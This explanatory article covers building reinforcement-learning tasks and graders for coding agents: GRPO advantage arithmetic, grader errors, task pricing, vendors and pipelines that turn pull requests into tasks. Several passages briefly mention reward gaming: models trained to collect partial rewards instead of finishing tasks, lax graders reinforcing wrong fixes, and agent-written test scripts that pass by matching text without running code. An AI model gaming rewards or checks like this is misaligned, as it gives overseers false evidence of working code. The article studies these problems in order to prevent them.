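# Building reinforcement learning environments and graders for coding agents

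## How a graded attempt becomes a training signal

A coding agent is a language model that works on software through a harness, a program that executes the model's commands and returns the results. The agent can open and edit files, run code and read error messages. AI companies improve these agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a software task many times, and an automatic grader scores each attempt. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine what it writes) to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. A complete attempt is called a rollout, and the score the algorithm receives is called the reward.

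This method suits software because a computer can run a program and check what it does. Barber and Denain gathered answers from 18 people at AI laboratories and their suppliers for a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI. They date the current wave to o1, a model that OpenAI trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. Laboratories have since extended the method to spreadsheets, office software and simulated websites, but coding remains a major source of demand.

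### Prompt, environment and grader

In *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code*, Mechanize engineer Stephen Yang divides a task into three parts. The prompt tells the model what to do, the environment is where it works, and the grader gives the finished work a numerical score.

Suppose a web application's sign-up form rejected passwords longer than eight characters, although the limit should have been 16. A user reported the bug, and the developers fixed it. They keep their code in git, which records each saved state of a project as a "commit", so anyone with a copy of the repository can restore the code exactly as it was before the fix.

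The prompt is then the text of the user's report, which says that the form should accept up to 16 characters and show an error message beyond that. The environment is the repository at the commit before the fix, usually inside a Docker container, a sealed package that holds the operating system, the libraries and the tools the agent needs. Every rollout starts from this state, because otherwise a difference in score might reflect a different starting point. The grader is a program that runs tests once the agent has finished. Some tests failed before the change and must now pass, such as one checking that the form accepts a 12-character password. Others passed before and must still pass, such as one checking that existing users can log in. The reward is 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise.

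According to Ege Erdil, Mechanize's chief technology officer, SWE-bench, a widely used public set of coding tasks, draws on existing issues from open-source projects and the code changes that resolved them. Each issue became a prompt, and the tests that came with the developers' change became the grader.

Barber and Denain found no standard boundary between "environment" and "task". An environment that clones a spreadsheet program may support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has just one, because setting up a repository at a given commit takes relatively little work.

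A grader doesn't have to run tests, either. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 50 papers in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* and concluded that executing the code gives the most faithful reward for resolving reported issues. But running a whole repository's tests for every attempt takes a lot of computation, and some research teams have used substitutes, such as the textual similarity between the model's change and the reference solution (a fix known to be right, usually the developers' own). Textual similarity can give a correct fix a low score, because two programmers can fix the password form correctly with quite different code.

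### One training step

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common algorithm for turning scores into weight changes. DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) for mathematics problems. NVIDIA, which sells hardware and publishes software for this kind of training, now recommends GRPO as the starting point wherever a program can verify success. Newer variants change parts of the algorithm.

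A step begins with a batch of tasks and a frozen copy of the current model. On each task the frozen copy produces a group of rollouts; DeepSeek used 64 per question. Language models choose each token (a word or a piece of one) partly by chance, so runs from the same commit go different ways. One rollout might raise the limit in the form and miss a second check on the server. Another might find both. The grader scores the whole group, and the algorithm computes an "advantage" for each rollout *i* from its reward *r*:

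Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

DeepSeek applied this formula to scores from a learned reward model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the same formula for rewards of 1 and 0 from a verifier, as in the password task.

Suppose that 2 of 8 rollouts pass. The mean reward is 0.25, so a pass lies 0.75 above the mean and a failure 0.25 below it. The squared distances average (2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625) / 8 = 0.1875, and the square root of that, the standard deviation, is about 0.433. Each passing rollout gets 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73. Each failing one gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. (The exact figures depend on which convention for the standard deviation the software follows, a point that *OR Else* (2026) raises. Dividing by 7 in place of 8 would give +1.62 and −0.54.)

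The same sum for other groups of eight shows that a result counts for more the rarer it is among its neighbours:

| Passes out of 8 | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none in the group | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none in the group |

To update the weights, the algorithm takes every token the model wrote, divides its probability under the updated model by its probability under the frozen copy, and multiplies that ratio by the rollout's advantage. It then adjusts the weights to maximize the sum of these products, which raises the probability of tokens from rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens from rollouts with a negative one. Two limits keep the update small. Once a token's probability has moved more than a set fraction in the favoured direction, moving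 it further doesn't increase the sum, and a separate penalty grows as the model drifts from a reference version of itself.

The older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second model, called a "value model", to estimate how well an attempt is likely to go. The value model is typically about as large as the model being improved. GRPO doesn't need one because it uses the group's average as the estimate.

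All tokens in a rollout share one advantage, which is crude for a coding agent. If a rollout fixes the password form after forty pointless commands, the update reinforces those commands along with the edit that mattered. DeepSeek also tried rewarding each step of the reasoning separately. NVIDIA's guide sketches a version for coding agents, with 0.3 for passing part of the tests and 1.0 for completing the task, and warns that too many partial rewards can train a model to collect them rather than complete the task.

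### Groups that teach nothing

In the first and last rows of the table, every reward equals the group's mean, so every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) When all eight password fixes are accepted, or all eight are rejected, the algorithm has no basis for reinforcing one approach over another. Only the drift penalty still affects the weights, and the eight rollouts have used computing time without providing any information about the task.

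*RePO* (2025) attributes such groups to tasks that are far too easy or far too hard, and to models whose attempts have become too alike. They also occur by chance. A model that solves a task a quarter of the time will fail all eight attempts in about 10% of groups of eight. At a success rate of 2%, it will fail all eight in about 85% of groups, and all 64 in about 27% of groups the size DeepSeek used. A larger group can therefore provide a training signal on a harder task, but the extra rollouts take more compute, which is one reason builders look for tasks that the current model sometimes solves.

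Some researchers have proposed dropping the division by the standard deviation because it gives extra weight to lopsided groups, those in which nearly every rollout got the same result. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dropping it reduces the weight of questions the model almost always gets wrong, whose few correct answers may be among the most useful things it could learn from. In a group of eight with one pass, the absolute values of the advantages add up to 66% of the total for an evenly split group with the division, and 44% without it. Either choice affects how much each task counts in training, and the person who wrote the tasks may never learn which was made.

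### Two kinds of grader error

The grader has been right in every example so far, but it can also accept a wrong solution, which is called a false positive. Suppose a rollout raises the password limit to 16 but checks the input so inefficiently that the page freezes when a user pastes in a whole document by mistake. The tests try only a few short passwords, which all work, so the reward is 1. Erdil, who gives the example of the pasted document, concedes that it is somewhat contrived. He says he has often seen another bug, in a pop-up window with a text box. The user drags the mouse to select some text and releases the button just outside the window, which closes and loses what they wrote. A typical test opens the pop-up, enters text and clicks save, so it passes without triggering the bug.

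A false negative is a correct solution that the grader rejects. The developers who fixed the password form might have given their new error message an internal label that users don't see, and written a test that looks for the message under that label. The label isn't in the bug report, so a rollout that corrects the limit and displays a clear message under some other label gets 0. Erdil describes the same problem with a new field on an application form. It arises because developers write such tests to protect their own code against later breakage, and their own code always has the label.

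The only thing the GRPO formula uses from each attempt is its reward. If the page-freezing fix is one of two passes in a group of eight, it receives +1.73, the same as the sound fix. If it is the only pass, it receives +2.65, and the only attempt in the group that the update makes more likely is a wrong solution. A correct fix that the grader rejected, in a group with two passes, receives −0.58, and the update makes it less likely. More rollouts do not solve this, since the same test will give the wrong result for the same kind of solution every time.

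### Three uses for one task

Barber and Denain distinguish three ways a lab can use a task, and reinforcement learning is the main one. An employee of one environment startup guessed that requests for reinforcement learning outnumber requests for evaluation by 10 or 20 to one.

In an evaluation, the model attempts the task and the grader scores the result, but the score doesn't change the model's weights. Researchers use it to choose between training methods or to check whether the latest version of a model has improved. Yang argues that evaluation and training have the same three parts but differ in how the scores are used, although that difference affects how much noise in the scores a laboratory will tolerate.

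The third use is to collect good attempts for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. *DeepSeekMath* describes a simple form called rejection sampling, which means running a model on the tasks, keeping the outputs with correct answers, and training on those. Of the eight password rollouts, the two that passed would become training text. The six failures would go unused, whereas GRPO would push the model away from them. Fine-tuning needs only one good rollout, so it suits tasks where good attempts are easy to get but too similar for GRPO to learn from. It also suits tasks without a reliable grader, as long as someone can identify a good attempt another way.

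The source of the attempts matters. In DeepSeek's experiments with a small model on two mathematics benchmarks, fine-tuning on attempts the model generated as it trained clearly beat fine-tuning on attempts collected beforehand from the starting model. The two methods performed about equally early on, but a gap opened later as the model moved away from its starting point. Those experiments don't show whether the gap is as wide for coding agents.

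Sellers often do not know in which of these ways buyers use their product. One founder told Barber and Denain that laboratories behind the frontier tend to use fine-tuning, because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up.

### Who builds the tasks

Some companies only build environments. Mechanize describes itself as a software company that builds environments, sells them to leading AI laboratories and trains no models of its own. Dina (2026) reported in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* that Bespoke Labs, another specialist, raised $40 million in July 2026, partly from insiders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

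A second group of environment vendors, including Surge, Mercor, Turing and Handshake, started out supplying human-labelled data. They mainly offer people, and can staff a large project faster than a laboratory could hire for it. They were still in the market in late 2026. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* lists Mercor, Surge and Turing among the American firms selling data, including environments, to Chinese laboratories. It also says that vendors get material for coding tasks by paying companies large sums for their repositories, including the bugs and the fixes that the companies' engineers made. Mercor acquired the environment builder Deeptune in July (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*) and announced a $750 million funding round in November (PYMNTS, 2026, *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform*).

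Labs also build tasks themselves. Barber and Denain point to job advertisements from xAI and Anthropic, and one founder told them that this in-house work had grown substantially. By building its own tasks, a lab avoids paying a vendor's margin and keeps its training priorities secret. In fields such as AI research, its own staff are also the experts.

Google has gone further and hired from a vendor. Dina (2026) reported in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup to catch up* that Google was in talks in August 2026 over a deal with Mechanize, then a firm of about 35 people. The deal was done by 12 September, according to Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), a Chinese summary of Business Insider's reporting. Mechanize's co-founder Tamay Besiroglu had joined Google DeepMind in August, and more than ten of the firm's engineers reportedly moved too. Mechanize has a new chief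 executive and expects to continue without its founding team, so it still belongs on the list of specialists, though it is no longer quite the firm whose staff explained grader errors above. Besiroglu had earlier co-founded Epoch AI, which published Barber and Denain's interviews, so Mechanize and those interviews are somewhat less independent as sources than they look.

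## Choosing tasks and deciding what to spend on them

The password form is a good illustration but is now a poor training task. Ege Erdil uses it as an example of a very simple task, in which the model edits one number and trying five or six inputs will usually show whether the edit worked. In Mechanize's June 2026 discussion, he says that a year earlier builders could take such tasks from public repositories, tests included, because models still often failed to carry out specific instructions. Leading models can now do these tasks. If all eight rollouts pass, the task gives GRPO no training signal, however much the builder paid for it.

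### Starting from failures in real use

Erdil advises using the model for real work and noting where it fails. The failed task must still be feasible for a model. A language model asked to pick up a microphone will score zero every time, so that task can't distinguish a better model from a worse one. He trusts failures that annoy the builder personally more than guesses about what other people need, and compares builders who guess to founders who build a product they wouldn't buy.

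Labs can also ask large customers what they tried and couldn't get to work. Customers tend to describe symptoms, so the lab has to work out which ability is missing. For example, if an agent destroyed data while debugging an outage, the underlying fault might be a habit of acting on guesses about the cause. A task aimed at that habit needs several interacting services and some way for the agent to do damage, but it can probably leave out most of the company's other software. Deciding what to leave out takes judgment, and Erdil doesn't claim to have a method for it.

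The ability that most needs work is often one that the model's makers have neglected. A model that writes excellent code but can't read a screenshot gains little from another thousand text-only tasks. The builders who spoke to Barber and Denain described a shift in coding tasks from fixing a failing test towards working as an engineer does, with an issue tracker and a code editor as well as the repository. One researcher wanted tasks that draw on shared skills, so that progress on one helps with others. Another thought a very heavy user of coding agents might be better than an AI researcher at finding the limits of the models' abilities.

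Tasks chosen this way become outdated as models improve. Scale AI's *Off-the-Shelf Frontier Data*, a sales page, offers ready-made coding tasks selected from cases where the best models still fail, and Scale will need to repeat that selection with each new generation of models. Jerry Wu, chief executive of Halluminate, which builds environments for financial work, told Inc. Russia that environments must roughly double in complexity every six to eight months to keep improving frontier models. Wu sells environments and gives no unit for complexity, so his figure is at best a rough estimate of the pace.

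### How often the model should succeed

Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks to have a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. These requirements are similar, but at such low rates chance strongly affects whether a group of rollouts includes a success. A task with a 2% pass rate would produce no successes in about 27% of groups of 64 (0.98^64 ≈ 0.27).

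| True pass rate | At least one pass in 8 | In 64 | In 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 47% | 72% |
| 2% | 15% | 73% | 92% |
| 3% | 22% | 86% | 98% |
| 5% | 34% | 96% | over 99% |

A builder who sees no passes in 64 attempts therefore can't tell whether the task is hard or impossible. A task with a true pass rate of 4.5% will still produce no passes in 64 attempts about one time in twenty. One founder told Barber and Denain that a task with no passes was acceptable only if a second person had solved it without seeing the answer, which at least shows that a solution exists and that the grader will accept it.

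It can be worth including some tasks the model never passes. One interviewee suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%. The easier ones provide a signal from the start, and as the model improves, it begins to pass some of the tasks that started at 0%. Once the model passes a task about 70% of the time, the same person would replace it with a harder one.

In GRPO with the usual division by the standard deviation, the absolute advantages in a group with a 70% pass rate add up to 92% of the total for an evenly split group. At a 2% pass rate they add up to 28%. By that measure, the 70% task still moves the weights more than the 2% task, so GRPO itself doesn't explain why a builder would drop the first and keep the second. A more likely reason is that the model already knows a way to solve the 70% task, so further rollouts mostly make it more consistent, while a rare success on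 a harder task may contain something new.

### Forgetting that the reward doesn't show

To save compute, Arctic-SWE, a system for reinforcement learning on software tasks from the data-storage company Snowflake, retires tasks that the model solves on every attempt and tasks that it keeps failing. Snowflake ran into a problem with retirement when it trained small models. A model with 4 billion weights, trained on 7,500 tasks, reached 65.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench whose tasks people had checked by hand. It then fell to 55.6% by training step 450, while the reward reported during training barely changed.

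The reported reward stayed up because it counted every retired task as solved. When the researchers froze the model's weights and ran it on its retired tasks again, the mean reward had dropped from 0.95 at step 350 to 0.85 at step 500. The model was losing skills that were no longer being tested. On the same check, a larger, 9-billion-parameter model's mean reward moved by at most 0.013. Snowflake hypothesizes that the smaller model lacks the capacity to retain a growing set of solved tasks while it learns the hard ones that remain, but two models are not enough to establish that. Whatever the explanation, it is worth retesting some retired tasks throughout a long run.

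A lax grader makes this worse, because some of the retired tasks were never solved. Snowflake trained the same model twice on 4,889 tasks, once with the tasks' original tests and once with stricter ones. By step 250, the model was solving 40.9% of the tasks on every attempt under the original tests, but 29.0% under the stricter ones. Retiring tasks based on the original tests would have removed hundreds of them too early.

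### From compute costs to a price per task

In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (August 2025), Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu of Mechanize tried to work out what a task should cost from the compute a lab spends on it. They started with the price of xAI's Grok 4, then $15 per million output tokens. They treated this as the lab's cost of compute, since a lab that uses its chips for training gives up the chance to sell the tokens those chips could have produced.

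By one estimate, a typical attempt at a frontier training task used 100,000 tokens and would use 500,000 within a year. A 500,000-token rollout costs $7.50, so one pass through the task with a group of 64 rollouts costs $480. Labs use a task more than once, in research runs and in the final training run, and five uses bring the total to $2,400.

They then argued that tasks and compute are complements, meaning that money spent on one is largely wasted if the other is poor. A lab that spends $2,400 on compute for a $100 task risks wasting the compute to save money on the task. So they predicted that within about a year labs would favour quality over quantity and pay a few thousand dollars per task for their flagship models. Mechanize sold expensive, hand-made tasks, so it had a commercial interest in this prediction.

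The multiplication is correct, but the result depends heavily on the token price. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* cites an index price of over $2 per million tokens in June 2026 and 99 cents on 5 September. An index price isn't directly comparable with the price of one leading model's output, so the last row of this table is a low extreme rather than a correction.

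| Tokens per rollout | Price per million | One rollout | Group of 64 | Five uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $15 | $1.50 | $96 | $480 |
| 500,000 | $15 | $7.50 | $480 | $2,400 |
| 500,000 | $5 | $2.50 | $160 | $800 |
| 500,000 | $0.99 | $0.50 | $32 | $158 |

The number of rollouts is uncertain too. The figure of 320 attempts per task, from 64 rollouts in each of five uses, is an assumption about what labs do, and Mechanize didn't measure it. Snowflake's best model from an earlier run on 3,606 tasks needed 43,520 rollouts, or about 12 per task. But that was a small model on a single machine, and *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) says that harder tasks generally need more rollouts.

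One critic agreed with the direction of the argument but thought it overstated spending on the average environment by perhaps ten times or more. Labs train on many small tasks as well as the long ones, and they may charge customers three times what the compute costs them. The $5 row in the table adjusts for this markup. The critic also expected labs to spend about a tenth as much on environments as on the compute to train with them, because labs have an established way to buy more compute but not to buy many more good environments quickly.

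That last point exposes a gap in the original argument. If tasks and compute are complements, a lab should spend more on each task as compute per task grows, but the two amounts needn't be equal. A lab that always spent a tenth as much on the task as on compute would also raise both in proportion, and it would pay $240 for a task where Mechanize's forecast implied a few thousand dollars.

### What labs pay

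Barber and Denain's interviews, published some months after the forecast, give the best available prices. Several people put a task at $200 to $2,000. A particularly complex software task might cost $20,000, but that was rare. Contracts often ran to six or seven figures a quarter, and one researcher had seen deals of $300,000 to $500,000. At the quoted prices, $400,000 buys somewhere between 200 and 2,000 tasks. (Barber and Denain set these prices beside Mechanize's $2,400 as if labs were already spending that much compute per task. It was a projection for the following year.)

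Exclusivity may explain part of the price range. Two founders independently said that an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one, so the same task could sell for $400 to each of several labs or for nearly $2,000 to one. According to ChinaTalk, vendors like non-exclusive deals because reselling a finished environment costs almost nothing and its value falls as models improve, so it pays to sell quickly and widely. Gross margins on ready-made data reach 80–90% at Micro1, another data vendor, according to Inc. Russia, citing TechCrunch. A lab that pays for exclusivity keeps both the task and its training priorities from competitors.

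Wages suggest how much human work these prices can cover. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* reports that the vendor Mercor pays its experts an average of $111 an hour across all professions. At that rate, $200 buys less than two hours and $2,000 about 18, before the vendor's checking costs and profit. Two hours might be enough to tidy up an existing bug report and its tests, but it seems too short to invent a realistic engineering problem, build its environment and test the grader against wrong solutions.

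Environments that support many tasks are priced separately from the tasks. Barber and Denain cite about $20,000 for a copy of a website and around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack. Spread over 300 tasks, the Slack copy adds $1,000 to the cost of each. This expense mostly doesn't apply to coding tasks.

### Why an evaluation task costs more

By June 2026 Mechanize was describing a different market from the one it had forecast. Stephen Yang said that labs want to buy cheaper training environments in very large quantities and will pay more per task for evaluations. He says this is because the training algorithm learns slowly and needs many examples, while the researchers who read evaluation scores can learn from a few good examples but have little time, so noisy results waste their attention.

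Erdil added a second reason, which applies the 2025 complements argument to evaluations. He said that a typical training run uses each task perhaps a couple of times, because repeating it too often leaves the model with too little variety to generalise from. Labs use a trusted evaluation far more. They score hundreds of internal versions of a model for each one they release, and because small changes produce small differences, they may run each task dozens of times per version. Running one task 30 times on each of 100 versions would take 3,000 rollouts, nearly ten times the 320 in the 2025 calculation. When a lab uses that much compute on one task, it makes sense to pay more for the task.

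Training still uses more compute overall because it involves so many more tasks, as Mechanize's head of quality, Max Niederman, pointed out. Mechanize had also just published its own evaluation, so it had an interest in saying that evaluations deserve larger budgets. But Yang's remark that labs buy training tasks cheaply and in bulk is more credible because it goes against the company's earlier sales argument.

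### How the forecast turned out

The forecast period ended in August 2026. Yang's account from two months earlier suggests that the forecast was wrong about ordinary training tasks, although some labs may well pay thousands for the hardest ones. The closest prices from late 2026 are for a related product, recordings of people working. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on data companies, gives 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $140 to $430, at seven yuan to the dollar) for a record of a user's actions in an application and about 10,000 yuan ($1,400) for a complete record of a piece of work. These recordings don't include the grader that a coding task needs, but their prices are in the same range as Barber and Denain's figures.

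Total spending is harder to estimate. Barber and Denain repeat a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. Wing VC, an investor in the field, estimates in *RL Environments for Agentic AI* that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on coding and computer-use environments, and expects growth of three to five times into 2026, which would keep the total below $500 million. Inc. Russia, citing Business Insider, reports that the research firm Gartner estimates spending on AI data will rise from under $1 billion in 2025 to nearly $6.5 billion in 2027. The 2025 figure looks too low unless Gartner counts only some kinds of data, since Kourabi and Patel put Scale AI's revenue alone at more than $1.4 billion in 2024.

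These sums are modest compared with spending on compute. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development compute in 2026. That figure covers far more than reinforcement learning, so it can't be used to confirm the critic's ratio of one to ten, but it is no evidence that labs spend as much on tasks as on compute.

Some buyers are also working to push prices down. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic deals with more than a dozen environment companies and probably wants many vendors so that some kinds of environment become a commodity. Managing that many vendors takes effort, which they think is why Anthropic requires vendors to follow common technical standards.

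### Few hand-made tasks or many generated ones

Erdil and colleagues describe a trade-off for a lab with a fixed budget. It can pay engineers to craft a few tasks with informative rewards, or use software to produce many more, which they say will be less varied and have weaker graders. They expected labs to turn to full-time specialists who spend months on a subject. In 2026 Erdil added that language models are poor at inventing tasks, because they can't predict what will be hard for other models and tend to leak hints about the answer or leave out something the agent needs.

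The argument for using many tasks is that this kind of training generalises poorly. Chetan Rane, who runs product for agents and environments at Scale AI, says in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) that some generalisation happens but has fundamental limits. If a model improves mostly at tasks close to those it practised, a lab needs tasks covering all the work it cares about, and a few hundred excellent ones will leave gaps. Automatic pipelines can already produce tasks in large numbers. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub, according to Kourabi and Patel.

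Both sides cite variety in their favor, which makes the number of tasks a misleading measure. Ten thousand small bugs that a program inserted into the same few repositories may be less varied than 300 problems from 300 companies.

Money may matter less in this dispute than the work of managing people and checking what they write. At $2,000 each, as many tasks as DeepSeek used would cost about $49 million, which a leading lab could afford. But at 18 hours per task, they would take about 440,000 hours, or about 220 people working full time for a year, and someone would have to check their work. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that finding experts was fairly easy and that the bottleneck was managing them and controlling quality. One worry was that contractors would have a language model write the tasks, and the lab would pay the price of handwritten tasks for generated ones.

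Something similar happens elsewhere in the data trade. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) describes a 5-million-yuan order that passed through layers of subcontractors until the pay fell to 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. The first 5% of the items were done carefully and the other 95% were padding, so a buyer who inspected only the first batch would have been satisfied.

A lab could settle much of the dispute by giving two training runs the same total budget for tasks and compute, with hand-made tasks in one and generated tasks in the other. Both runs would start from the same model and use the same training method, and the lab would compare the results on real work that resembles neither set of tasks. The budget has to include compute because, as Mechanize points out, bad tasks waste it. Snowflake's comparison of curated with uncurated tasks keeps the number of tasks equal, so it can't show whether the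 money for curation would have been better spent on more tasks. The lab would also need to repeat the experiment with models of different sizes, because Snowflake's two models differed so much in how well they retained what they had learned.

Labs probably have some of the evidence already. Huxiu reports that buyers now train with and without each vendor's data to see whether it helps, and permanently drop vendors whose data doesn't. Those results are private, though, and they compare vendors whose tasks differ in subject, price and difficulty as well as in production method.

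## Turning a code repository into a runnable task

Most automatic pipelines follow SWE-bench and start from a pull request, a proposed change that a project's developers review before merging into the code. Few pull requests come with both a usable bug report and usable tests. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich et al., 2026) started with 29.5 million GitHub pull requests and ended with 32,079 tasks, about one for every 920 pull requests.

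### Picking a change and separating the fix from its tests

Only 8.6 million of those pull requests included tests, and about 806,000 of these also referred to an issue, a public report of a bug or request. The team then dropped the less active repositories, which left about 584,000 candidates. Setting up a repository takes about the same effort whether it yields one task or fifty, and in the major languages a fifth of the repositories held roughly 80% of the tasks.

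The builder next splits each change into the fix, which the agent mustn't see, and the tests, which the grader needs. File names are usually enough to separate them, but not when developers put tests in the same file as the code they test, as Rust programmers often do. *MindForge* (Chen, Chawa and colleagues, 2026) first splits each change with a program and hands the difficult cases to an agent. About 10% of the environments it had built still couldn't be split cleanly. A bad split usually shows up as tests that pass on the old code, either because the tests for the bug ended up with the fix or because part of the fix ended up with the tests.

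### Restoring the old code and installing its dependencies

Git can restore the project to the commit before the fix in seconds. Builders also remove the later commits so that an agent can't look up the answer. Installing the libraries the project needs is much harder. An old project may depend on versions that its developers never wrote down, and a fresh installation can fetch newer, incompatible ones. If a library is missing or has changed, the tests crash both before and after the fix, so a good task looks broken.

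Badertdinov and colleagues compared ways of automating this step on 103 repositories, in ten languages, that people had already set up by hand. In the simpler method, a language model read a fixed list of files, wrote installation commands and revised them using the error messages. It matched the manual result 12% of the time on one attempt and 16% of the time within ten. An agent that could explore the repository and keep debugging matched it 27% of the time on one attempt and 63% within ten. To save money, the team gave each repository only one attempt when building the dataset, and only around 20% of repositories succeeded.

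In compiled languages such as C++, the test script needs to recompile the program after applying the fix. Otherwise, the tests run the old version and a correct fix appears to fail.

Once the installation works, the builder can save the finished container as an image, a file that can start any number of identical containers. MindForge requires its agent to write a Dockerfile, a list of instructions for building the image from a clean base, and the pipeline then checks the Dockerfile by building the image from scratch. This is harder for the agent, but it lets other people inspect the instructions and rebuild the environment elsewhere.

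### Writing the statement

Developers write issues for colleagues who know the project, so they often leave out details an outsider needs. Some issues rely on a linked discussion that the agent can't open. Others omit a name that the tests expect, like the internal label in the password example.

Badertdinov and colleagues removed unclear issues by having three language models rate each one and keeping only those that all three found adequate. This cut the dataset from 41,349 tasks to 32,079, but probably left many unclear issues in place. In a trial on SWE-bench issues that people had already rated, a single model with the chosen prompt was right 83% of the time when it flagged an issue as unclear, but caught only 10% of the unclear ones. (The team doesn't say that the 10% refers to unclear issues, but only that reading fits its reported accuracy.) Three models should catch more, since any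 one of them can reject an issue.

Missing names are easier to fix. The same team lists the functions and classes that the tests call, with their inputs and a short description, so that a builder can add them to the task statement. When a pull request has no linked issue, a model can write the statement from the developers' description and the change itself, but the statement may then give away the solution. The team released more than 120,000 additional tasks of this kind, with installation instructions but without the ready-made images provided for the main set.

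### Testing before and after the fix

The standard validation runs the tests twice, once on the old code and once with the reference solution applied. Tests that go from failing to passing are called fail-to-pass tests, and those that pass both times are called pass-to-pass tests. Builders discard a task with no fail-to-pass tests, because leaving the code unchanged would score as well as a correct fix.

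Running a test once without the fix and once with it isn't enough to catch flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code. A test that passes half the time regardless of the fix has a one in four chance of failing the first run and passing the second, which makes it look like a fail-to-pass test. CodeMidas, a pipeline covered below, runs two copies of the starting code, which must both fail, and four with the reference solution, which must all pass. The same flaky test would get through about once in 64 tries. Tests that are flaky less often are harder to catch. One that wrongly fails a correct solution one time in twenty will pass all four reference runs 81% of the time, and go on to reject some good rollouts in training.

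Test results can also be misread, because test programs report in different formats and, in Scala and related languages, the names and order of tests in the printed output can change from run to run. Badertdinov and colleagues therefore use structured reports where they can. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba, avoids the problem by having an agent write a test script for each task. Whatever the language, the script returns zero if the solution passes and another number if it doesn't.

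But a script can produce the right numbers without running the project, for example by searching the source files for a line from the fix. The Alibaba team had various models build scripts for 320 pull requests and used another model to inspect them. Claude Opus 4.5's scripts distinguished the old code from the fixed code 85% of the time, or 78% when scripts that only matched text were excluded. Both the Alibaba and MindForge pipelines now reject such scripts during construction. A script that does run the code can still be a poor grader, because the standard validation tries only one correct solution and one wrong answer, the unchanged code.

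### What the pipelines produce from merged changes

Zhipu AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, used a similar process for *GLM-5* (2026). Its pipeline determines how to install each repository, generates the test commands and uses a language model to write the code that parses the test results. It also adds requirements to the task statement where the tests depend on them.

| Pipeline | Starting material | Usable tasks | Languages |
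|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-rebench V2 | 29.5 million pull requests | 32,079 | 20 |
| SWE-Universe | 33.3 million pull requests | 807,693 | more than 10 |
| GLM-5 | issues with their pull requests | over 10,000 | 9 |
| MindForge | about 3,900 pull requests | about 1,700 | 4 |

The success rates behind these totals vary widely. SWE-Universe filtered its pull requests down to about a million and built environments from 76% of them. MindForge's success rate was 49%. In SWE-rebench V2, only 7% of the 584,000 candidates became tasks that passed validation.

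Much of the difference probably comes from how much work each pipeline does per task. Badertdinov and colleagues worked out how to install each repository once, using its most recent task, and reused the result for all the older tasks. The Alibaba team ran a separate agent on every pull request, let it try again for up to 100 turns, and allowed it to write new tests if there was no simple way to run the developers' own. This uses more compute and makes some of the grading depend on tests written by a model. To reduce the compute needed, the team trained a smaller model specially for the job.

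Even when the yield is high, some tasks can be flawed. Chen and colleagues at Alibaba acknowledge that some of their task statements are ambiguous and that some tests don't match the statement. They estimate that their dataset is about as good as the first version of SWE-rebench, but the model they used to judge quality agreed with human labels only 79% of the time.

How easily a repository installs also affects what the model practises on. The Alibaba team's builder succeeded on 85% of Python pull requests and 58% of those in C and C++. Python makes up a quarter of its dataset and C and C++ less than 5%, although GitHub projects are unevenly spread across languages to begin with. The MindForge team thinks, from a preliminary analysis, that most of its failures were requests for new features, which need a more thorough grader than bug fixes do.

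Another way to avoid old dependencies is to recreate the old problem in the current code. *Change2Task* (2026) describes a pipeline that undoes a past change in an up-to-date copy of the repository, either by reversing it directly or by having an agent rewrite the affected code. The target tests must pass on the healthy code, fail once the problem is back, and pass again after the repair. The pipeline produced 900 tasks from 1,130 pull requests. Four coding agents solved 41.1% of the tasks in both the original and the recreated versions, and an individual task had the same result in both versions about 90% of the time. Because many tasks could share one modern environment, setup time fell by 58% and storage by 71%.

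### Building tasks from source code alone

Tasks built from pull requests cover only what developers happened to change. *CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds tasks from source code without needing issues, change history or existing tests. Many of the team work at Xiaomi, which makes the model they trained.

An agent looks for a feature that outside code can call, such as a command-line tool or a library function. It deletes the core of that feature and adjusts the surrounding code so the project is still a sensible starting point. In the password example, it might remove all the password-checking code and ask the solver to write it again. The deleted code becomes the reference solution. The task statement specifies the inputs, the behaviour and any public names, and leaves the internal design to the solver.

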